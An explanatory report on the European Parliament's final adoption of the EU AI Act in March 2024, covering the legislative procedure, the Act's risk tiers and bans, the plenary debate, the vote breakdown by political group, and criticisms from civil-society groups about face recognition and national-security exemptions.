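# The European Parliament's final adoption of the AI Act, 13 March 2024

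## What Parliament was asked to approve

The European Parliament approved the Artificial Intelligence Act in Strasbourg on 13 March 2024. The law sets rules for AI systems in the European Union according to the risk they pose. Members voted 523 to 46 in favour, with 49 abstentions.

Parliament had to decide whether to accept a text that its negotiators and those of the national governments had settled in December 2023. The AI Act, now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in all 27 member states, so national parliaments do not have to write it into their own law. It aims to let companies sell the same AI product across the EU without meeting a different law in each country, and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law.

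### How the text reached the chamber

The EU makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, then each examine the proposal and may amend it. Each examination is called a "reading", and there can be up to three. The law passes only if both institutions approve the same wording. More than 85% of laws made this way are finished at first reading, according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*.

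The Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The member states unanimously agreed their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) records. Parliament agreed its own position on 14 June 2023, with 499 members in favour, 28 against and 93 abstaining, according to Medtech Insight's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote*.

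Immediately afterwards, Dragoș Tudorache asked the chamber to send the file back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. The minutes of the sitting, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), show that the chamber agreed. Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, were steering the bill as rapporteurs for the two committees in charge, Tudorache for Civil Liberties and Benifei for Internal Market. Parliament's first reading, which could have ended with the June text, therefore stayed open, and that text became Parliament's opening position in the negotiations.

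Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated the Act in trilogues, closed meetings where they seek a common text. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the last round ran for more than 37 hours and ended on 8 December 2023. It produced a provisional agreement, a text that negotiators for Parliament and Council have accepted but neither institution has yet approved.

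France and Germany spent the intervening weeks arguing for lighter duties on the most powerful AI models, partly to protect their own companies. Germany accepted the deal on 30 January 2024, when the liberal party in its coalition dropped its objections, and France followed. Austria circulated a statement of its concerns about data protection. The member states' ambassadors nonetheless endorsed the deal unanimously on 2 February, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* describes. Parliament's two committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions.

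### One amendment and one vote

The European Parliament's resolution of 13 March, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), "adopts its position at first reading", replacing the amendments of June 2023. Under Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), Parliament sends this position to the Council. If the Council approves it, the act becomes law in Parliament's wording. If not, the Council adopts its own position and a second reading begins. The AI Act was therefore not yet law after the March vote, although much of the press treated the vote as the end of the matter. DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) is a typical headline.

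The looser usage is understandable, though. On 2 February, the day the ambassadors endorsed the deal, the Council's representative promised in a letter to Parliament that the Council would approve Parliament's position if it matched the agreed text. After that, Parliament was the only lawmaking institution of the two that had yet to commit itself.

Members were asked to approve a single amendment, number 808, which replaced the Commission's proposal with the whole of the negotiated text. The chairs of the two committees, Anna Cavazzini and Juan Fernando López Aguilar, had tabled it on the committees' behalf. No other amendments were tabled, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the outcome that reproduces the amendment in full and runs to more than 430 pages. The roll-call record on HowTheyVote.eu's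 *Artificial Intelligence Act* therefore has only one entry, "Accord provisoire - Am 808".

The lack of rival amendments was partly due to Parliament's rules. Under Rule 59 of the Rules of Procedure then in force (European Parliament, 2023), a provisional agreement had priority and was put to a single vote. A political group, or enough individual members to reach a set threshold, could ask the chamber to vote on amendments instead, and the chamber would decide whether to do so. They could also propose rejecting the bill. If the AI Act had been defeated in the single vote, the President of Parliament would have set a new deadline for amendments and a later vote.

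The rules allowed members to amend the text, but politically this was impractical. The Council had promised to approve the Act only if Parliament adopted the text as negotiated. Changing even one ban would have ended that promise and allowed governments to reopen every concession they had made in December. A second reading would probably have run past the European elections of June 2024. Members who thought the limits on police surveillance too weak, or the burden on small companies too heavy, had to either accept the Act as it stood or vote against all of it.

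The text was also unfinished. EU laws have equal force in every official language, and specialist lawyer-linguists normally check that the versions match and that the cross-references work. Agence Europe (2024) pointed out two days before the vote that they had neither translated nor corrected the consolidated AI Act, and the text itself carried a warning to that effect. The annex of serious crimes for which police may use live face recognition refers to point (e) of the list of bans, which is about scraping photographs, instead of point (h). Article 54 has two paragraphs numbered 2, and a sentence in the article on fines for model developers is missing a verb. These errors don't change what the law requires, but they are why a corrected version had to follow.

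### Four tiers of risk

The Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it.

At the top are practices that Article 5 bans. One example is building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, that is, by having software collect people's photographs wholesale from the internet or from security cameras. There are eight bans in all. The others cover:

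- manipulative techniques that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unfair treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, outside a list of exceptions.

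The next tier, high-risk systems, takes up far more of the text. A system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. The list includes software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates.

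Before its first sale, a company selling recruitment software of this kind would have to identify the risks to applicants' health, safety and rights. It would have to keep that analysis up to date for as long as the system is in use. It must also examine its training data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and correct what it finds. The software has to keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and come with instructions clear enough for the employer to interpret its output. The company then draws up technical documentation and a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and registers the system in an EU database. Some of these duties are imprecise. Article 9, for instance, requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it.

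A provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves completed human work. A program that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. The provider makes this assessment itself, but it must document its reasoning and still register the system. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a program that scores applicants on their personal data would almost certainly not qualify.

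At the next level down, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, meaning an image, recording or video that falsely appears authentic, must disclose that it is artificial. For plainly artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice is enough. Providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output so that other software can detect it as artificial.

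The Act adds almost no obligations for all other AI systems, such as spam filters. Providers and deployers must ensure that their staff know enough about AI to handle it properly, and they may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. Existing law on data protection, consumer rights and employment continues to apply. For these systems too, national governments may not restrict development, sale or use unless the Act explicitly allows it.

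The tiers can overlap, and the same technology can fall into several of them. An employer, for example, may not use emotion recognition on staff, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings it is a high-risk system, and the organisation using it must also tell the people exposed to it, except for some lawful uses in criminal investigations.

### The rules for general-purpose models

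Classifying AI systems by use works badly for models that have no single use, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These can draft a contract, write code or assess a job applicant, depending on what somebody builds with them. The March 2024 text included a chapter on such models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked, and set two levels of obligations for them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other companies the information they need to build on the model safely and lawfully. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the model's training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. Developers who release a model openly, with its weights (the numerical values the model has learned), are exempt from the documentation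 duties but not from those on copyright and training content.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce EU-wide risks. They must also protect the models and the hardware they run on against intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a new supervisory body inside the Commission. The exemption for open models does not apply here.

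Because capabilities are hard to measure, the negotiators added a presumption that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform. Ten thousand chips, each carrying out a million billion such operations a second, would reach that total in under twelve days. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

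The number of calculations used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do, and better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France instead thought the threshold was too low, which would bring in more companies, and gave way only at the end. Agence Europe reported that France did so after obtaining regular updates of the figure. The text lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology develops, without a new law.

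### The fines

The maximum fine for using or selling a banned system is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with sales of €10 billion would risk a fine of €700 million. Breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and deepfakes, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. Giving the authorities false or misleading information carries up to €7.5 million or 1%. The European Parliament's press release on the December deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, had given this last percentage as 1.5%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

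National authorities or courts impose these penalties, but the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

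## The debate of 12 March and the vote of 13 March

Parliament debated the AI Act late in the afternoon of Tuesday 12 March 2024 and voted on it the next day. There were no rival amendments, so the speeches could not change the text. Members discussed what Parliament had won and lost in the negotiations and what Europe should do next. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024), many speakers praised the quality of the text and the victories of Parliament's negotiators. In Parliament's verbatim report, however, speakers often combine praise with a complaint.

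### The rapporteurs' speeches

Benifei opened the debate in Italian. He called the Act the world's first binding law on AI and gave Parliament credit for the Act's bans, which he said would apply by the end of the year. He cited the bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on software that infers people's ethnicity, religion or politics from biometric data. He also said that no algorithm would be able to predict that a particular person will commit a crime, and that employers would always have to inform workers and involve unions when they used AI. These last two promises went further than the Act, which bans crime prediction only when it is based solely on someone's profile or personality, and requires employers to inform staff and their representatives only about high-risk systems.

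He also talked about recruitment software that systematically marks down women and non-white applicants, and about deepfakes, which phones and computers would in future recognise by an invisible watermark. On copyright, he said that creators have a right to recognition of the economic value of their work, and that developers had to stop using protected material without safeguards for its owners. He was especially keen on the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Parliament had wanted. It requires some organisations to work out how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it.

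Tudorache, speaking in English, spent less time on the contents of the Act. He thanked the members from other groups who had reduced more than 3,000 amendments to a single negotiating position, and said he would have thanked the Council too had it been present. The EU had passed a series of digital laws since 2019, and he said that making them work together would be "the test of our lifetime". He wanted the new AI Office to join its counterparts in the United States and the United Kingdom in a "strategic triangle", and later in a wider network, so that governments could respond together to unforeseen developments. He also wanted the EU to use its full diplomatic influence to export its rules.

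Towards the end he raised artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI more intelligent than humans. He said it would open up "infinite possibilities" but also raise ethical, moral and "even existential questions". He described the Act as a first answer to them and said that governance had to be ready for sudden leaps in what AI can do. Nobody else in the debate mentioned the subject. Speaking as a parent, he finished by saying that the law made him more confident about his children's future.

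The widely quoted lines from these two speeches are condensed versions from the press release that the European Parliament issued after the vote. Benifei's quotation joins the start of his speech to its last sentence and omits his remarks about copyright and watermarks. Tudorache's keeps his remarks about the social contract and warfare but omits those about artificial general intelligence and the alliance with Washington and London.

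Both men spoke again at the end. Benifei argued that regulation alone would not put Europe in the lead. He said the EU also had to invest jointly in research, share the computing power of its supercomputers, and complete its capital markets union, the long-running project to let investment flow more easily between member states. He accused his own country's government, under Giorgia Meloni, of announcing laws and committees on AI without setting aside any money for it.

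Tudorache listed the questions the negotiators had faced for three years: whether they had struck the right balance between protection and innovation, whether citizens were safe enough from the technology and from governments or criminals who might abuse it, and whether the law would keep up with the speed of change. He answered "absolutely, yes" to all of them, a bolder claim than in his opening speech, where he had described the Act as only a first answer. He also named migration and border management among the areas where Parliament had obtained new prohibitions. The Act lists several uses of AI in those areas as high-risk, but none of its eight bans is specifically about borders.

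### Supporters who wanted a different law

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the bill, gave the longest speech. He told young visitors in the gallery that the December talks had lasted 38 hours, longer than any other trilogue in the EU's history. He said Parliament had initiated the rules on general-purpose models, and that the Act would not have been effective without them. He thought enforcement distinguished the Act from voluntary schemes elsewhere. More than 350 organisations had joined his AI Pact, a programme for applying the main rules voluntarily before they became binding. He also promised start-ups access to European supercomputers. Three of these already ranked among the world's ten most powerful, and two more were on the way.

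Breton ran well over his time. Jan-Christoph Oetjen, the German liberal chairing the debate, let the political groups' speakers run over as well, then allowed only five members who were not on the speaking list to speak. Seán Kelly, an Irish EPP member who had sat through the whole debate hoping for one of those slots, told Oetjen that members were "getting sick of it".

Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP who spoke for the Legal Affairs Committee, voted for the Act but criticised it more sharply than any other supporter. He said the Act would suit a leading AI nation, but Europe was not one, and he warned the EU against becoming the world's parking-ticket office. He found the wording unclear and wanted the AI Office to issue guidelines quickly, so that companies would face one interpretation across the EU and know where the Act overlapped with other laws. He also said that developers needed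 good training data, including personal data, and that small companies needed a great deal of help.

Svenja Hahn, another German, spoke for the liberal Renew group. Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian who spoke before her for the social democrats, had given her the rest of his time. She made two objections to the Act that other members usually raised separately. She said that it left bureaucracy and uncertainty that large technology companies could cope with more easily than small ones, and that Parliament had failed to persuade the member states to accept a ban on live biometric surveillance, although it had secured important legal hurdles. She said that the negotiators had improved the Commission's proposal, but that she would have liked more enthusiasm for innovation and stronger civil rights. She abstained in the vote the next day.

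The two Green negotiators were sure how they would vote, although both had wanted a stronger law. Kim van Sparrentak of the Netherlands called the Act "a revolutionary step", but she had wanted bans without loopholes, binding environmental standards, and compulsory testing of all large language models and image generators instead of only the largest. Sergey Lagodinsky of Germany said the law was weaker than Parliament had wished. He still thought it "much better, than no regulation at all", because he saw the alternative as a Wild West.

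Vitanov said there "probably are" shortcomings in the law, but he blamed the governments for them, not a lack of effort by Parliament. The governments had no representative in the chamber to reply. Vitanov also described the Act as one of the most heavily lobbied pieces of EU legislation and contrasted Parliament's public meetings with the secrecy of the Council.

### Nationalists in favour, the left against

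Jean-Lin Lacapelle, a member of France's Rassemblement National, welcomed the Act on behalf of the nationalist ID group. As an example of the dangers of AI, he cited a fake video of his party colleague Marine Le Pen speaking Russian, which he said a spokesman for President Macron's party had circulated. He was pleased that police would be able to use AI to look for kidnapping victims, investigate possible Islamist attacks and fight child abuse imagery. He was also pleased that the negotiators had rejected what he called scandalous proposals from the left, including a ban on using AI to predict irregular border crossings. He thought the text still had serious gaps, but he voted for it.

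Cornelia Ernst, a German member of The Left, agreed fairly closely with Lacapelle about what the text allowed, but saw the same omission as a reason to vote against it. Although she approved of better protection for workers, she said that the Act lacked bans on AI in migration and border control, and that a long list of exceptions had hollowed out the ban on live face recognition that Parliament had agreed in 2023.

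Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member speaking for The Left group, was angrier about how the law had come about. She said that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had a furious desire to be first at something, and hoped that the next Parliament would not let itself be pushed into a deal whatever its terms. She objected that the text allowed biometric tracking and put the profits of the richest ahead of safety, and argued that Europe would do better to come second than to tell the world that snooping on citizens was acceptable. Sandra Pereira, a Portuguese member of the same group, expected employers to use AI to exploit workers further and called for shorter hours, higher pay and earlier retirement.

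Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan separatist who belonged to no group, objected that Spain had already spied on Catalans with Pegasus, spyware that infects phones, while the EU institutions looked on. She asked how anyone could believe that governments had requested the exceptions in good faith. Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party, which campaigns for digital rights, also attacked the Act as a licence for mass surveillance.

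Kosma Złotowski of Poland, a member of the conservative ECR group, listed the group's priorities that the text included, such as an exemption for research and lighter burdens on small companies. Vincenzo Sofo, an Italian in the same group, approved of the bans but spent much of his time on Google's image generator, which had recently caused an uproar. He said that "woke" algorithms had stopped it from producing pictures of white men, and saw this as evidence that AI could become a weapon of ideological manipulation.

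### The result

On Wednesday, Parliament voted on the AI Act second, after the European Media Freedom Act, a law to protect journalists and the independence of the press. The Left had asked the chamber to vote on amendments to that law instead of the version agreed with the governments, but lost by 535 votes to 56. The European Parliament's *Resultados das votações* (2024), the official list of results, contains no such request for the AI Act, which went straight to a single vote. The AI Act also had a wider margin than the media law, which passed by 464 votes to 92, with 65 abstentions.

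The table follows the breakdown by HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles European Parliament roll calls.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EPP (centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Renew (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| ECR (conservative) | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| ID (nationalist right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
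| Non-attached | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **523** | **46** | **49** | **87** |

In all, 618 members voted. The EPP, S&D and Renew supplied 362 of the votes in favour, enough to pass the Act even if everyone else had voted against it. A majority of those voting in every group except The Left supported it.

The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against, though only 29 of its members took part. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists the other opponents by name. Six were from Greens/EFA: the four Pirates (Breyer and the Czechs Marcel Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa) and two French members. Ponsatí and two fellow Catalan separatists, Carles Puigdemont and Antoni Comín, also voted no, as did both Greek communists. Markus Ferber, a German, was the only opponent in the EPP.

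To the right of the EPP, members split largely by national party. In the ECR, nearly all the Poles and all the Italians voted for the Act, while members of Spain's Vox, the Czech Civic Democrats and the Flemish nationalists of the N-VA abstained. In ID, Lacapelle's party and most of the Italian Lega voted in favour. All nine members of the German far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) abstained.

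Germany stands out in the abstentions more than any political group does. German members cast 19 of the 49, although they made up only about one in seven of those voting. The 19 were nine members of the AfD, six liberals, two members of the EPP and two of The Left. Every German Renew member who voted abstained, including Hahn and Oetjen, the chair of the debate. Five of these six liberals belonged to the FDP, although the party had stopped blocking the deal in Berlin in January.

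French members, whose government had also resisted the deal, cast 65 votes in favour and 7 against, with one abstention. No Italian or Polish member voted against. Among the ten countries for which HowTheyVote.eu lists results, support was weakest in Czechia, with 11 members for, 5 against and 4 abstaining.

Members can correct the record afterwards, but a correction doesn't change the result. Dorien Rookmaker, a Dutch conservative recorded as voting in favour, later said she had meant to vote against. Monika Hohlmeier, a German member of the EPP, said she had meant to abstain.

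The Act received 24 more votes in favour, 18 more against and 44 fewer abstentions than in June 2023, when Parliament voted by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions. Turnout was almost the same, but the text had changed. The June version was Parliament's own and contained the ban announced in Agence Europe's headline, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric identification*. The governments later added many exceptions to that ban, which one would expect to win votes on the right and lose them on the left. Euronews (2023) reported that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, voted against the Act in June because of its face-recognition rules. She voted for it in March, as one would expect, but she is only one member, and some of the June abstainers may simply have decided by March that they wanted a law.

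### Why the opponents disagreed with each other

In a statement quoted in Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act*, The Left called the Act "not ambitious enough" and accused the EU of compromising citizens' safety in its rush to be first. The group said that the governments had insisted on exemptions for national security and favoured the big technology companies. It argued that the exceptions severely undermined the good parts of the proposal.

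The Pirates' objection was narrower. In Patrick Breyer's *Pirates*, a press release from the day of the vote, Kolaja said that Europe clearly needed rules on AI and that this law had its merits. He had negotiated rules on e-proctoring, software that monitors students during online exams and, if badly trained, may mistake noise in a dormitory corridor for cheating. But the governments had inserted what he saw as a legal framework for tracking people with face-recognition cameras, and he thought this outweighed the law's merits.

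Most of the Greens shared that worry but voted for the Act. In the Greens/EFA statement, Lagodinsky conceded that protection against face recognition "could have been more robust", but pointed out that the negotiators had substantially improved on the Commission's proposal. The Pirates compared the Act with the ban Parliament had voted for in June 2023, and by that measure it was a defeat. Lagodinsky compared it with the 2021 proposal, or with having no law at all. Both comparisons are fair, but members could no longer choose the June text on 13 March. Voting against the Act made sense only for a member who preferred no law for the time being to this one, or who believed that rejecting it would lead the governments to offer a better text.

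The AfD's reasons for abstaining overlap with the left's more than one might expect. Christine Anderson (2024), in *AI*, asked what would stop the police from searching the whole population with biometric surveillance, or banks from restricting the payments of citizens the authorities disliked. She also feared that over-regulation would make Europe fall behind in technology, and complained that other parties had blocked her party's amendments. She wrote that the text was flawed, but that rejecting it would have meant abandoning regulation altogether. Under Parliament's rules a defeat would not have ended the matter, but with elections so close she may have been nearly right.

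Brussels Signal also reported a different explanation from her colleague Markus Buchheit. He supported regulating AI in principle but thought that each country should do it according to its own priorities, because the EU was too slow and bureaucratic. No improvement to the text would have met that objection. The Left, by contrast, wanted the EU to impose stricter rules on governments and companies everywhere.

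### First reactions

After the vote, Roberta Metsola, the President of Parliament, said that the law would let Europe lead the world in digital innovation based on its democratic values, DW reported. Breton posted "Democracy one, Lobby zero" on social media and added that the EU was regulating "as little as possible – but as much as needed". Renew congratulated Tudorache.

Kroet covered the press conference for Euronews in *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority*. Benifei said there that implementation was now the main task and that a directive on AI in the workplace was being prepared for the next Parliament. Tudorache again talked about promoting the rules abroad with like-minded partners.

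The social democrats' S&D Group claimed the most credit, titling its statement *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*. In it, Benifei said that his group had defended strong protection of fundamental rights in every round of negotiations "without making any concessions". Parliament had in fact given up a good deal, including the complete ban on live face recognition in public places that it had voted for in June 2023.

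## What civil society and industry still objected to

Campaign groups had mostly welcomed the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023. Aszódi, in *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, applauded it on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, because it would protect people against face recognition in public spaces. By March 2024 the same groups were criticizing the Act. Access Now's *The EU AI Act*, a press release from the day of the vote, called the law "littered with concessions to industry lobbying". Three weeks later, Amnesty International published *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), which it wrote with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the digital rights network EDRi and other groups.

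Trade associations complained that the law was unclear and expensive to follow. Most of these complaints concern particular clauses, so readers can compare them with the Act's text and with Parliament's position of June 2023.

### Live face recognition by police

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 banned live face recognition in public places by anyone, and deleted the three exceptions for police that the Commission had proposed. Article 5(1)(h) of the adopted Act again has three exceptions. Police may use live identification where strictly necessary to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find people suspected of serious crimes.

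The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) argued in *Packed with loopholes* (2024) that the exceptions "ultimately undermine the whole purpose of the ban". It feared that police would use them to identify and arrest protesters. Parliament, however, described the excepted situations as "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined" in its press release on the vote, extracts of which are reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Parliament approves AI Act with large majority* (2024).

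Suppose that police are looking for a murder suspect and want to use live face recognition in a city's main railway station. Article 5 sets these conditions:

- The country must have passed a law that allows live identification for this purpose and this offence. Without one, the ban applies in full.
- The offence must be on the list in Annex II, as murder is, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.
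- The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in the EU database. In an emergency they can register it later.
- A judge, or an independent authority with binding powers, must authorise the operation in advance, on objective evidence that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete everything.
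- The operation must cover only the period, the area and the people strictly necessary.
- The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and may not act against anyone solely because the software reports a match.
- They must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, of each use.

Some of these conditions are stricter than those in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which set the minimum at three years instead of four and let police apply for authorisation after an urgent operation, with no deadline. ECNL was also wrong that police could skip the impact assessment in urgent cases, since the emergency rules cover only registration and authorisation, but it was right that the public would not see the assessment.

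Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate who voted against the Act, thought these conditions would achieve very little. In the Pirate Party's *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act*, issued after the committee vote in February 2024, he said, without giving a source, that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for offences listed in the Act. He argued that governments could use these warrants to justify permanent biometric surveillance of any public space in Europe.

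Even if the number is right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the text. Six thousand people are about one in 75,000 of the EU's population. If they travelled like everyone else, about two a day would pass through a station with 150,000 daily passengers, and a police chief might well consider that a good reason to leave the cameras on. But the judge has to decide whether scanning this station, for this period, is necessary to find a specific person, and a list of fugitives who could be anywhere in Europe isn't evidence that any particular one will pass through it.

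Breyer's worry makes more sense as a prediction that judges will be lenient. Article 5 sets no maximum duration for an operation, no limit on the number of people police may look for at once, and no bar on renewing an authorisation. A government could try to use a series of approvals to scan a few busy stations almost constantly. The cameras would scan the face of everyone who walked past, including people on their way to a demonstration. The Commission must publish annual figures on live identification by police, which should at least show whether this is happening.

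Another difference from the June text is that the restrictions don't apply to private companies or administrative authorities, as Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) pointed out in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*. If the railway company itself wanted to scan passengers for known fare dodgers, Article 5(1)(h) would not prohibit it. The company would instead have to comply with the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, which already restricts the use of biometric data.

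AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations wrote to the German government on the day of the vote, asking it to ban biometric mass surveillance without exceptions. Article 5 permits such a ban because it lets countries adopt stricter rules.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission issued guidelines on them two days later. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but about a year after the bans took effect, none had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Organisations may be obeying the bans. But the same analysis describes enforcement as highly scattered, with several authorities in one country responsible for different bans, so authorities may also not be looking very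 hard for violations.

### Searching recordings

Police can also run face recognition on stored footage, for example from a station's security cameras. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban this unless a judge had approved it beforehand and police needed it to investigate a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

The adopted Act treats software for retrospective remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition run on recorded footage, as high-risk instead of banning it. Under Article 26(10), police using it to look for a suspect need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

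Breyer said that police would be able to search recordings "even for petty offences", and the article sets no minimum level of seriousness. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi made much the same objection and added that a vague "threat" of an offence could be enough.

Amnesty International and its partners went further and said that this threshold is lower than the one in existing data protection law. This is misleading, because Article 26(10) leaves that law in force, and that law allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. They had a stronger case in rejecting the idea that searches of recordings do less harm because they take place later. Months of recordings can show where someone has been and whom they met, which can reveal more than the current location that a live system can show.

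### Providers who classify their own systems

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system with a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. Article 6(3) of the adopted Act lets the provider decide that its system is an exception. ECNL called this a "dangerous loophole" and pointed out that it also frees the organisations that use the system from their duties. Amnesty and its partners blamed the change on heavy lobbying by industry.

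Parliament, however, had accepted an exception of this kind in June 2023, and Access Now objected to it even then in *Big wins, but gaps remain*. In Parliament's version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk had to send its reasons to the national authority, which had three months to object. Providers that misclassified their system and started selling it before the three months were up risked a fine.

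The final text is stricter about which systems qualify for the exemption, because a provider must also rely on one of the grounds listed in *Article 6*, which the European Commission has published online. But it is looser about checks, because no authority has to review the provider's reasoning before the product goes on sale. Under Article 80, an authority can reclassify the system later and can fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules.

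ECNL doubted that authorities would have the money and staff for such checks. It was especially worried about one of the permitted grounds, that a system supposedly only prepares a decision. This could cover a program that summarises benefit claims for an official. But if the official reads only the summaries, what the program leaves out may decide the case.

The European Commission addressed this kind of case in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, involving a human does not in itself exempt a system under the draft. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* explains that providers also can't avoid high-risk classification with a disclaimer if customers will realistically use the product for a high-risk purpose. This would make the exception harder to abuse, but it would not restore the check before sale.

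### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. Parliament's June 2023 position kept the Commission's proposed wording on military systems, while the Council's position contained this wider exclusion, as ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* noted at the time.

ECNL argued that a government could invoke national security to introduce systems that the Act otherwise bans, including mass biometric surveillance, without carrying out an impact assessment. It said that France and Hungary had already used national security to justify restrictions on assembly and expression. It argued that the EU treaties allow national security exceptions case by case, but not an exemption for the whole field. It also thought that the AI Act had been the deciding factor in favour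 of a similar exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty.

The Act's preamble gives the lawmakers' justification for the exclusion. For military and defence systems, *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The same article makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU arguably had little power to regulate in this area. The exclusion also covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If police use the cameras in the railway station to catch robbers, the Act applies, even if the intelligence service uses them too.

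The two purposes may be hard to tell apart in practice. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, says the line between national and public security creates legal uncertainty. It adds that other laws may limit the exclusion, and that a future ruling could bring it into line with existing case law. Until then, the government that benefits from calling a system a matter of national security usually also decides whether it is one. ECNL found no clear way for anyone affected to challenge that decision.

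### Migration, policing and the closed register

In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. The final Act bans it only in workplaces and education, so AI "lie detectors" at the border are classed as high-risk rather than banned. The Act also narrows Parliament's ban on crime prediction and lets police sort people by biometric traits in ways that Article 5(1)(g) otherwise forbids.

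In *A dangerous precedent* (2024), the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition of migrants' rights and digital rights groups accused EU lawmakers of refusing to ban discriminatory risk assessments of migrants and forecasts that help border guards push people back. Parliament shares the blame with the governments, at least on risk assessments. Aszódi had complained in 2023 that Parliament's own position did not ban them.

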